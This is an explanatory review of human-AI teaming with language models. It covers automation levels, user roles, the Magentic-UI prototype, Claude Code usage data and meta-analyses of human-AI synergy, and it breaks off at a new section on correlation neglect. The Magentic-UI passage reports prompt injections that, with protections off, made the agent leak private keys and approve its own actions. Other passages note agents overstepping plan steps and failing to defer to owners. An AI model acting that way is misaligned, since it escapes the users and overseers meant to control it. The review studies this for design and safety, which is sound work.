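# Language models as assistants, co-pilots and simulated adversaries in human-AI teams: design patterns and safety trade-offs

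## What is a human-AI team, and which decisions does each side hold?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to finish a task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of the research with military uses in mind, uses much the same definition. In many such teams, the AI is now a large language model, which generates text and can also operate other software. Most of the theory predates these models and comes from studies of aircraft cockpits, process plants and robots.

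A computer on a company's network looks up the address of a suspicious website, which triggers a security alert. A language model reads the computer's logs, checks the site against public databases of malicious addresses, and proposes cutting the machine off from the network. An analyst accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. A week later, a colleague reviews the closed case to check whether the decision was right. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes a similar alert with three possible outcomes, which are to quarantine the machine, pass the case to a person, or keep watching.

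Zhu also lists roles for each side: models can act as assistants, co-pilots or adversarial simulators, while people guide policy, supervise execution or audit outcomes. The list is one sentence long, and Zhu does not define the roles or support them with an experiment.

An *assistant* answers or advises when asked, and the person decides and acts. In the alert example, the model is an assistant if the analyst asks it whether the site is malicious and does the rest alone. A *co-pilot* works on the task alongside the person, proposing steps or carrying some of them out, such as drafting the quarantine order. An *adversarial simulator* plays an opponent (an attacker, a rival, a critic) so that people can test a plan, a system or themselves. The security team might have a model play the intruder and look for a way round the quarantine. The word *agent* describes how a model works, which is by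 using software tools to carry out a multi-step task, so the same agent can be a co-pilot in one task and a simulated attacker in another.

On the human side, *guiding* means setting goals and limits beforehand, such as a rule that the model may never disconnect a payment server. *Supervising* means watching or approving actions as they happen. The analyst does this when responding to an *approval prompt*, a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before an agent takes it. *Auditing* means checking results afterwards, as the colleague does a week later.

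These names don't specify who decides. Zhu's chapter describes two cases that involve the same technology and the same kind of event but give the decision to different sides. In the suspicious website case, the system can quarantine the machine on its own. In the incident response case, models parse the logs and propose steps, but analysts validate the output and make the final decision.

### Four stages, each with its own holder

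In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

| Stage | In the alert | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collecting logs and reports on the website | The analyst runs each search | The model picks the sources and fetches them |
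| Analysing | Working out whether the machine is infected | The analyst reads the records | The model gives a verdict |
| Choosing | Quarantine, escalate or watch | The analyst weighs the options unaided | The model selects one |
| Acting | Cutting the machine off | The analyst does it by hand | The model sends the command |

In the opening example, the model does nearly all of the gathering and analysing, and the analyst makes the choice. This gives the analyst less control than it seems to. If the model never fetched the logs of the neighbouring machine, which is also infected, all three options the analyst can choose from address the wrong problem.

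Parasuraman and colleagues described automation of the choice itself with a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the machine offers no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle levels matter most for the alert. At level 4 the machine suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Levels 5 and 6 differ mainly when the analyst doesn't respond. The infected computer then stays online at level 5, but at level 6 the machine quarantines it once the time to veto runs out.

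The National Academies committee reports the complaint that levels-of-automation scales lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, longtime researchers of these levels, reply that the levels can change over time and that designers have to decide how to divide the work anyway. Their reply seems right, but it leaves open how the two sides should keep each other informed once the work is divided.

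In *adaptive* automation the system changes the level of automation, while in *adaptable* automation the person does. A 2021 review that the committee cites found that studies comparing the two generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference, though the reviewer called the research base limited. However, an overloaded operator may have no time to change the level.

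The committee also considered which stages of a task to automate, relying mostly on experiments with simulated tasks and earlier kinds of automation. It concluded that machines that help people understand a situation do the least harm to their ability to step in later. Recommendations can also help if people can easily see the basis for them, but they may bias the decision. Automating a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, leaves people least aware of what is happening. Intermediate levels of automation kept people better informed than full automation did, but generally did not solve the problem. However, a machine may have to act where people are too slow, and the committee gives cybersecurity as an example.

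A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee summarises, offers a test for whether a person really holds a decision. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. An analyst with two hundred approval prompts in the queue at three in the morning has the first two, but does not have the time or understanding to really hold the decision.

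### What a machine needs to be a team member

The National Academies committee defines a team member by interdependence and some degree of autonomy: it does part of a shared task, and the others must take its actions into account. A map or a helmet doesn't qualify, even though a soldier depends on it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI a teammate. He argues that the word leads people to expect too much, and that terms such as "supertool" or "active appliance" make it clearer that the person is in control. The committee answers that soldiers already work with animals, and that calling something a team member doesn't grant it equal authority or responsibility. Its members report general agreement that the human should be in charge, because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and perform better when they stay engaged.

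Both camps want the person in command. The team metaphor adds a list of things to build. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two requirements: users must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and they must be able to direct it. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, started from what people need to work together. They must agree to work towards shared goals, be able to predict one another, be open to one another's direction, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share. During an army exercise, Klein and colleagues watched a brigade commander telephone a staff officer to ask whether he had noticed a change on the shared display, because the display gave the commander no way to know who had seen it.

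Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into three requirements for designers of robots, and all three carry over to the alert:

- *Observability*: each side makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible to the other. The model lists which logs it read and which it could not open.
- *Predictability*: each side acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. The analyst knows that the model will always ask before disconnecting a server.
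- *Directability*: each side can influence what the other does. The analyst can halt the quarantine halfway, and the model can warn the analyst that closing the case now would leave a second machine exposed.

The requirements apply to both the human and the model. If the analyst knows that a colleague is running a planned test on that computer but doesn't tell the model, the model will treat the test as an attack.

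Johnson and colleagues also separate two reasons for relying on a partner. A *hard* dependency exists when one side cannot do the job alone, as when an analyst has a million log lines to read in ten minutes. A *soft* dependency is an opportunity to do better, as when the model mentions that the same computer had a string of failed logins last week. Their impression is that soft dependencies often separate great teams from good ones. They also warn against maximising all three requirements, because too much information can do as much harm as too little. For example, an analyst who receives every step of the model's work effectively has a second log file to read.

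Some of this is harder with a language model than with an autopilot. Klein and colleagues observed that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable, and that people hesitate to adapt to a system that keeps adapting to them. They also doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could fully take part in the kind of agreement people make with each other. Language models have removed one of the obstacles they described, since an analyst can now state a worry in plain English and get a relevant answer, but fluent conversation doesn't make a model's next action predictable.

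### Measuring the pair

A team can still decide badly even if the machine meets all these requirements. Five terms describe how well the two sides perform together, and the figures below are invented to show how the terms differ.

*Augmentation* means the person with the model does better than the person alone. *Synergy*, which some researchers call complementarity, means the pair does better than whichever of the two is better alone. Suppose the analyst alone judges 80 of 100 alerts correctly and the model alone judges 90 correctly. A joint score of 86 is augmentation without synergy, and a joint score of 94 is both. At 86, the company would get more correct calls by removing the analyst's power to override the model, though it may have other good reasons to keep that power, such as accountability.

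*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, an analyst might close a case because the model called the website harmless, or quarantine the three computers on the model's list without checking for others.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. How often the analyst agrees with the model is a poor measure of this. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no quarantine decisions right and the analyst overrides ten. The team gets all 100 right if the analyst overrode the model's ten errors, but only 80 if the analyst overrode ten correct decisions, even though the agreement rate is 90% in both cases.

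*Error correlation* is how much the person and the model tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose each misses one attack in ten, and the team responds whenever either raises a flag. The team then misses 1% of attacks if their misses are independent, and 10% if they always miss the same attacks, in which case the second reader adds nothing. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the team misses a share of 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. Having the analyst read the model's verdict before looking at the logs probably raises ρ.

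### Bainbridge's irony

All five measures treat the analyst's ability as fixed, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why it may change. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets little practice at handling failures, even though takeovers tend to come when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

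Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, described this in several kinds of ability. Manual skill fades without use. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they recall often, and they only build a working understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Getting a sense of the current situation also takes time. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has just been called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

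Monitoring the machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The task is also logically contradictory, because the operator must judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable even though the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator.

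Bainbridge's short paper draws on earlier studies and industrial experience rather than a new experiment, and later research on automation has largely supported its argument. The National Academies committee cites the "lumberjack effect", a 2014 finding that more automation improves results when the automation works and may worsen them when it fails. Losing an existing ability through lack of practice is now called *deskilling*. Bainbridge used the word for the reduction of a skilled job to monitoring, which she thought workers felt as a loss of status. At one plant she knew of, managers had to stay through the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

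One of Bainbridge's remedies was to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. The committee cites later work in which periods of manual control helped people retain their skills. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. By that reasoning, a security team whose model is almost never wrong should set aside the most time for handling alerts without it.

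## What changes as a model moves from assistant to co-pilot to agent?

The operators Bainbridge described lost practice because the machine did the routine work. A language model can take over work in smaller steps, and each step changes who starts an action, who can stop it and when a mistake is noticed.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without the user's involvement. They sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. From least to most autonomy, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To compare the levels, they imagine one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

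### From answering to acting

In the simplest pattern, the model replies to a question and then does nothing until the user types again. The user can stop the process by ignoring the reply. If the reply gives a wrong figure for job losses, the user sees the figure before anyone acts on it, but may have to look it up elsewhere to recognise the error.

The model can also make suggestions while the user works. In Feng and colleagues' example, it proposes search terms when the user opens a browser and completes lines of code when the user starts analysing data. The model starts some steps, but they take effect only if the user accepts them. A careful user may spot a faulty line of code on reading it. Otherwise the error appears when the program runs or later, when the line is already mixed in with code the user wrote.

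Both patterns make the user an *operator*, who does the long-term planning. Feng and colleagues recommend this role for high-stakes expert work and for people still learning a skill. They also put commercial "copilots" at this level, but a co-pilot that drafts plans and carries out steps fits their next level better.

In joint planning, the user can be a *collaborator* or a *consultant*. A collaborator directly edits the plan the agent drafts and divides the tasks with it. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. Either can start a step, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant has less control, commenting on the plan and pausing the agent to ask for changes, but may be unable to edit its output or take over.

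Reviewing an agent's plan lets the user catch misunderstandings early. If the agent plans to study employment and the user cares about wages, the user can correct the plan before either spends an hour on the wrong topic. The user can't catch mistakes in execution this way, because "summarise the main reports" reads the same whether or not the agent later misreads them. People may also plan differently with a machine. *Atlas* (2026), a paper on making sense of long agent runs, cites a study in which people gave human helpers the general aim but gave AI systems exhaustive, script-like instructions, because they trusted the systems less to infer what mattered. Such instructions may give the agent little to go on when a step turns out to be impossible.

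In execution with approvals, the user is an *approver*. The agent shows its plan for information only and starts work. It contacts the user when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. It might ask a user in the consultant role what the final report should contain, but it asks an approver only to confirm a format it has already picked. The user can refuse any action that comes with an approval prompt, but choosing a poor dataset triggers no prompt, so that error first appears in the finished report, where the user may miss it.

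In the last pattern, execution under observation, the *observer* can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. An error may appear in the log as it happens, but someone has to be reading the log to notice it. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this pattern may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see possible exceptions in sealed test environments and in material so complex that the user's corrections would add mistakes.

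*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of when people give feedback. Feedback before a task can prevent serious errors but takes effort up front. Feedback during a task lets the agent adapt, provided the agent notifies the person in time. Feedback after a task doesn't interrupt anyone, but it comes too late to change that task.

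### Magentic-UI, which combines several patterns

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets people plan with an agent, work alongside it and approve its actions. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs three others, which operate a web browser, write and run code, and handle files. The software treats the user as another member of the team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user too.

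Work starts with *co-planning*. The user types a task, and the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan in plain English that gives each step a title, details and a named agent. The user can rewrite the plan or ask for another, and the agents start only when the user accepts a plan.

The Orchestrator then repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works, and tells one of the agents what to do next. If the plan has failed, it drafts a new one and asks for the user's approval again. The user can watch the browser live, pause the agent, use the same browser and hand control back. Mozannar and colleagues call this *co-tasking*. It lets the user solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or pick a different seat on a shuttle bus. The agent can also interrupt the user, but its instructions are to try the other agents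 first.

An *action guard* checks every action before it runs. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers an approval prompt, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because it might open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user. The guard therefore relies heavily on that model's judgment. Mozannar and colleagues also often saw an agent do more within a step of the accepted plan than the step's description implied, so the plan only loosely limits what the agent does.

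Researchers tested the agents on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and running code. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the agents completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. The researchers then added a simulated user, another language model without tools, that the agents could ask for help. When the simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model, the agents asked for help in 4.3% of tasks and completed 42.6%. When it was GPT-4o with a solution plan written by a person, they asked for help in 10% and completed 51.9%. People score about 92% on GAIA.

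Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback could improve results at a fraction of the cost of doing the tasks by hand. They call their figures a lower bound because real users can step in whenever they like. Calling them a lower bound seems too generous, because in the 51.9% run the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents had produced none, and its notes often contained the correct answer. Those tasks could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained.

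The team also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Seven edited plans, usually to add a preference. Six thought the system didn't need their approval to add an item to a shopping cart, though participants did want to be asked before payments. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, but only five of the 12 wanted to use it frequently.

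*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for what appear to be the same sessions. Users working with the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the user believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when the browser showed two.

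None of the 24 attacks tested on Magentic-UI succeeded against its default settings. The attacks included fake browser updates and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in a web page to hijack an agent. With the protections off, injections made the agent hand over private keys and log in to its own interface to approve its own actions. An approval prompt is therefore only useful if the agent can't give the approval itself. The default protections also included an isolated workspace and a browser with no saved logins, so the test doesn't show how much the approval prompts contributed.

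### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people share everyday work with agents, which a laboratory study of a dozen people can't show. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

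On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four rounds, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, occasionally more than a hundred. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. These shares count every decision equally, though a single execution decision, such as which database to overwrite, may matter more than the rest of the session.

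Users seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. They reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The study of 400,000 sessions also rated how well each user understood the task, regardless of their job. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert on that script. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's led to about twelve. Under the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

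A coding background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met the strict measure 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Users apparently need subject knowledge more than programming skill to guide the agent well, and most of the gain comes from getting past the novice stage.

The evidence for this is weakened because the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, but that doesn't remove the problem. It also had no data on whether anyone used the finished code, and no comparison group working without Claude. The study therefore describes how users and Claude divided the work,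 but can't show augmentation.

### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a program whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts their scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which links higher autonomy to progress in capability.

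Usage data partly support Feng and colleagues. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest 0.1% of stretches in which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas improved capability alone would probably have caused a jump with each new model. Newer users let Claude run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

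The same product can run at different levels of autonomy. Users partly choose the level, but developers set the default. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default on most of its plans from human approval to automated review.

Capability still limits which roles can work. The consultant and approver roles depend on the agent asking for input at the right times. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run commands and manage files, but they didn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. A developer can tell such an agent to seek help with difficult decisions, but it will miss some. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a more convincing version of the claim, in which an agent's capability sets the maximum level of autonomy and people choose a level at or below it.

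Feng and colleagues' proposed measure of autonomy still depends on capability. They would first run an agent alone on a set of tasks, then gradually add help from a user until it passes. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. Under that test, a better model could move its user from approver to observer without any change in the agent's design.

A more capable model also changes what a person can check. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks done through Claude's API, but only 67% on complex ones. It suggests one likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

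Better displays may not solve this. In a later experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 new participants to judge finished answers from Magentic-UI, now running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw either the usual record of the agent's steps or a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the usual record and 37 of 48 with the new display. They spotted errors faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). With so few participants, these differences are all uncertain.

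Neither study compared weaker and stronger models on the same tasks, so the effect of capability on how well people check a model's work remains unmeasured. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so results may improve even if people catch a smaller share of them. But making the user an approver doesn't guarantee that they can judge what they are asked to approve.

### Teammate or tool

Shneiderman's objection to the word "teammate" is part of an old dispute. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a partner and Douglas Engelbart imagined a system that extends a person's abilities and stays under that person's control.

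Supporters of the term "teammate" point to what newer agents do. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) uses the term for an agent that does work similar to a human member's, including coordinating with the rest of the team. Researchers can then apply what they know about managing human teams, while allowing for differences such as the lighter social and emotional burden an agent places on its colleagues. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*. Their definition of teaming requires a shared goal, divided responsibility and continuing negotiation, and they excluded studies of people who were just using an AI-supported tool.

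The line between tool and teammate is hard to apply. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found five different kinds of team. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI photographed targets from the air. Hughes and Habli object that the usual definitions depend on the AI being perceived as a teammate, which is difficult to measure. Citing their review, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) notes that nearly half of this literature studies an assistant arrangement in which the user always starts the action. Much of the evidence on AI teammates therefore concerns systems that could be called tools at least as accurately.

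*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article that draws on aviation, takes a middle position in which the co-pilot helps monitor the flight and can take over tasks, but the pilot makes the critical decisions and is responsible for them. The article cites the 1977 Tenerife airport disaster, in which junior crew members' reluctance to challenge the captain was a factor. A clear chain of command is safer if subordinates speak up, which people don't usually expect a tool to do.

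The word "teammate" seems to fit best in the middle of the autonomy range. According to Feng and colleagues, users and agents exchange the most information when the user is a collaborator. A user who is only an observer can't give the agent any input, so past a certain point more autonomy makes an agent less of a teammate.

### Patterns, benefits and typical failures

| Pattern | User's role | Main benefit | Typical failure |
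|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on request | Operator | The person controls the whole task | The person acts on a wrong answer without checking it |
| Suggestion inside the work | Operator | Help arrives without a break in the work | A plausible error blends in with the person's own work |
| Joint planning | Collaborator or consultant | The person can correct misunderstandings before the work starts | The plan is sound, but the agent carries out a step badly or goes beyond it |
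| Execution with approvals | Approver | The agent handles long tasks while the person can veto risky actions | The person approves out of habit, or a bad choice triggers no prompt |
| Execution under observation | Observer | The agent never has to wait for a person | Errors build up before anyone reads the log |

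## When does a person with a model decide better than either alone?

A person who approves a model's work improves it only by overruling the model when it is wrong. In experiments, people on average don't do this well enough. A model's help usually improves a person's results, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two would alone.

### What the experiments found

The largest collection of evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. This meta-analysis pools the results of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. By 26 October 2026 it held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. An effect size is one measured difference between two groups, so an experiment that scores both speed and accuracy supplies two.

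Vaccaro and colleagues express every difference as Hedges' g. This is the average score of people with AI minus the average score of the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10. The pooled g of 0.53 for augmentation would put the average for people with AI at about 75 points, higher than roughly 70% of the people working alone. For synergy, the pooled g was −0.35, which on the same scale puts the pair 3.5 points below whichever of the two does better alone.

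Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9%, allow the synergy comparison, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because researchers identify the better member after seeing the scores. When the person and the AI are about equally good, researchers pick whichever was luckier. This bias matters in close cases, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one found when one member is clearly better.

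The averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that real differences between experiments, rather than chance, account for about 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% in synergy. Excluding outlying experiments raises synergy to −0.20, still clearly negative. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, possibly because small studies with weak results are harder to publish, so 0.53 may be somewhat too high. The estimates also don't cover long-term outcomes such as learning or whether people keep their skills.

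AI agents using GPT models searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, which could have introduced more errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test. They also had an agent built on Claude check samples of the work. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It also checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers point out that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

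An earlier analysis makes it less likely that the automated method produced the main result. The same three researchers collected studies by hand for *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and almost none appear in the new analysis. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. Synergy is still uncommon with generative AI, but the margins of error overlap with the new figures, so the two analyses don't show that generative AI has made it rarer.

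### Which pairs do better

Whether the person or the AI is better alone seems to matter most. In the 2024 analysis, pairs achieved synergy (g = 0.46) when the person was better, and did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) when the AI was better. But in both analyses, augmentation was greater when the AI was better than the person.

The kind of task matters too. The 2024 meta-analysis found synergy of −0.27 for decisions between fixed options and 0.19 for tasks in which people created something, though the latter wasn't clearly above zero. Decisions made up about 85% of the effect sizes, so the negative average mostly reflects people choosing whether to accept a suggested answer.

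Dividing the work between the person and the AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, augmentation and synergy were higher when each handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance. Augmentation was also higher in the 2026 analysis when the AI explained its answers, but explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

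Vaccaro and colleagues treat the 2026 patterns as ideas for future experiments. They tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways too. The result on divided work is the most believable because it has a clear explanation. Each side can do what it does best, and nobody has to judge between two complete answers.

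### Why the pair rarely beats its better member

The difficulty of judging between two answers is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question. Suppose the person and the model each reach an answer, and the person then makes the final choice. If they agree, the person keeps the shared answer. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *B* be the share of cases that both get right, *D* the share on which they disagree, and *q* the chance that the person sides with whoever is right. Then:

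team accuracy = *B* + *D* × *q*

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the same calculation in a more general analysis. If a person is right 75% of the time, a model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of cases. Only the model is right in 21%, only the person in 11%, and neither in 4%.

The model is therefore right in about 65% of the disagreements (21.25 out of 32.5). A person who always deferred to it would have a *q* of 65% and a score of 85%, the same as the model's. To achieve synergy, the person has to choose correctly more often than that. The highest possible score is about 96%, because in the remaining cases both answers are wrong.

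Errors are rarely independent, since a hard case is often hard for both. If the person is wrong with probability *h*, the model is wrong with probability *m*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

share both get wrong = *hm* + ρ√(*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*))

With a correlation of 0.5, the share both get wrong rises from 4% to 11%.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
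|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 71% |
| Only the person right | 11% | 4% |
| Only the model right | 21% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 11% |
| *q* needed to beat the person alone | 35% | 21% |
| *q* needed to beat the model alone | 65% | 79% |
| Ceiling | 96% | 89% |

Correlation between the person's and the model's errors lowers the highest accuracy the team can reach. It also gives the person fewer chances to correct the model, so the person has to be right about a larger share of the remaining disagreements to achieve synergy. At a correlation of about 0.73, the highest that these two accuracies allow, the person is wrong whenever the model is wrong, so synergy is impossible.

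The table also shows why augmentation is much easier. A person who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score 80% in either column, which is better than the person alone but worse than the model. With independent errors, any *q* between 35% and 65% puts the score between those two, and the range is wider with correlated errors. Both meta-analyses found the same pattern on average.

It also suggests why pairs do better when the person is the stronger member. In this example, a person who never changes an answer has a *q* of 35% and needs 65% to match the model. If the accuracies are swapped, so that the person is right 85% of the time, the same person starts at 65%, level with the better member. Any good use of the model's advice then produces synergy.

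Another explanation, from Vaccaro and colleagues, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%. If people's errors on the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, people chose the right answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI, and would have had to do so in about 69% to beat it.

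### How often people and models make the same mistakes

The correlations measured between people and models leave some room for the two together to decide better than either alone. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compares how well people and four models detect synthetic images in legal evidence. The correlation between people and any one model was between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

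*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judgements about AI safety. The correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and a model on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. Because the groups and the model were almost equally accurate, a *q* of about 55% would have been enough to beat the model.

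A person therefore has more to add to a model than a second model does, at least if the person forms a view before seeing the model's answer. But when one side is much better, a low correlation between their errors isn't enough to ensure that combining them helps. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of specially trained models with a majority vote of experts on 89 management research pitches. Only the models were right on 32 pitches, only the experts on 13, both on 24 and neither on 20. These figures imply almost no correlation between their errors. Someone who always sided with the right one when they disagreed would have scored 78%, well above the models' 63%. But just to beat the models, that person would have had to choose correctly in more than 71% of disagreements.

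An employer can measure all this before buying a model. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital test how far a model's errors overlap with those of its own clinicians. The test would need little more than past cases with known outcomes, and the hospital would learn much more from it about how a clinician and the model would perform together than from the model's accuracy.

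Good confidence signals help the person choose. Guo and colleagues cite research in which a less accurate model made a better partner because its confidence more reliably separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own results, like the sum above, cover only choosing between finished answers or combining them. A person and a model could exceed the ceiling if their conversation led to an answer that neither had at the start.

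A formula could also make the choice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. However, a simple average can be less accurate than a strong forecaster alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), people and models ranked 30 live Kickstarter projects by how much money the projects would raise. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the best model scored 0.74 and the best of three trained investors scored 0.45. Their combined ranking scored 0.67.

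### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also choose badly because they misjudge how strongly agreement between sources supports a conclusion. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rely on the same evidence.

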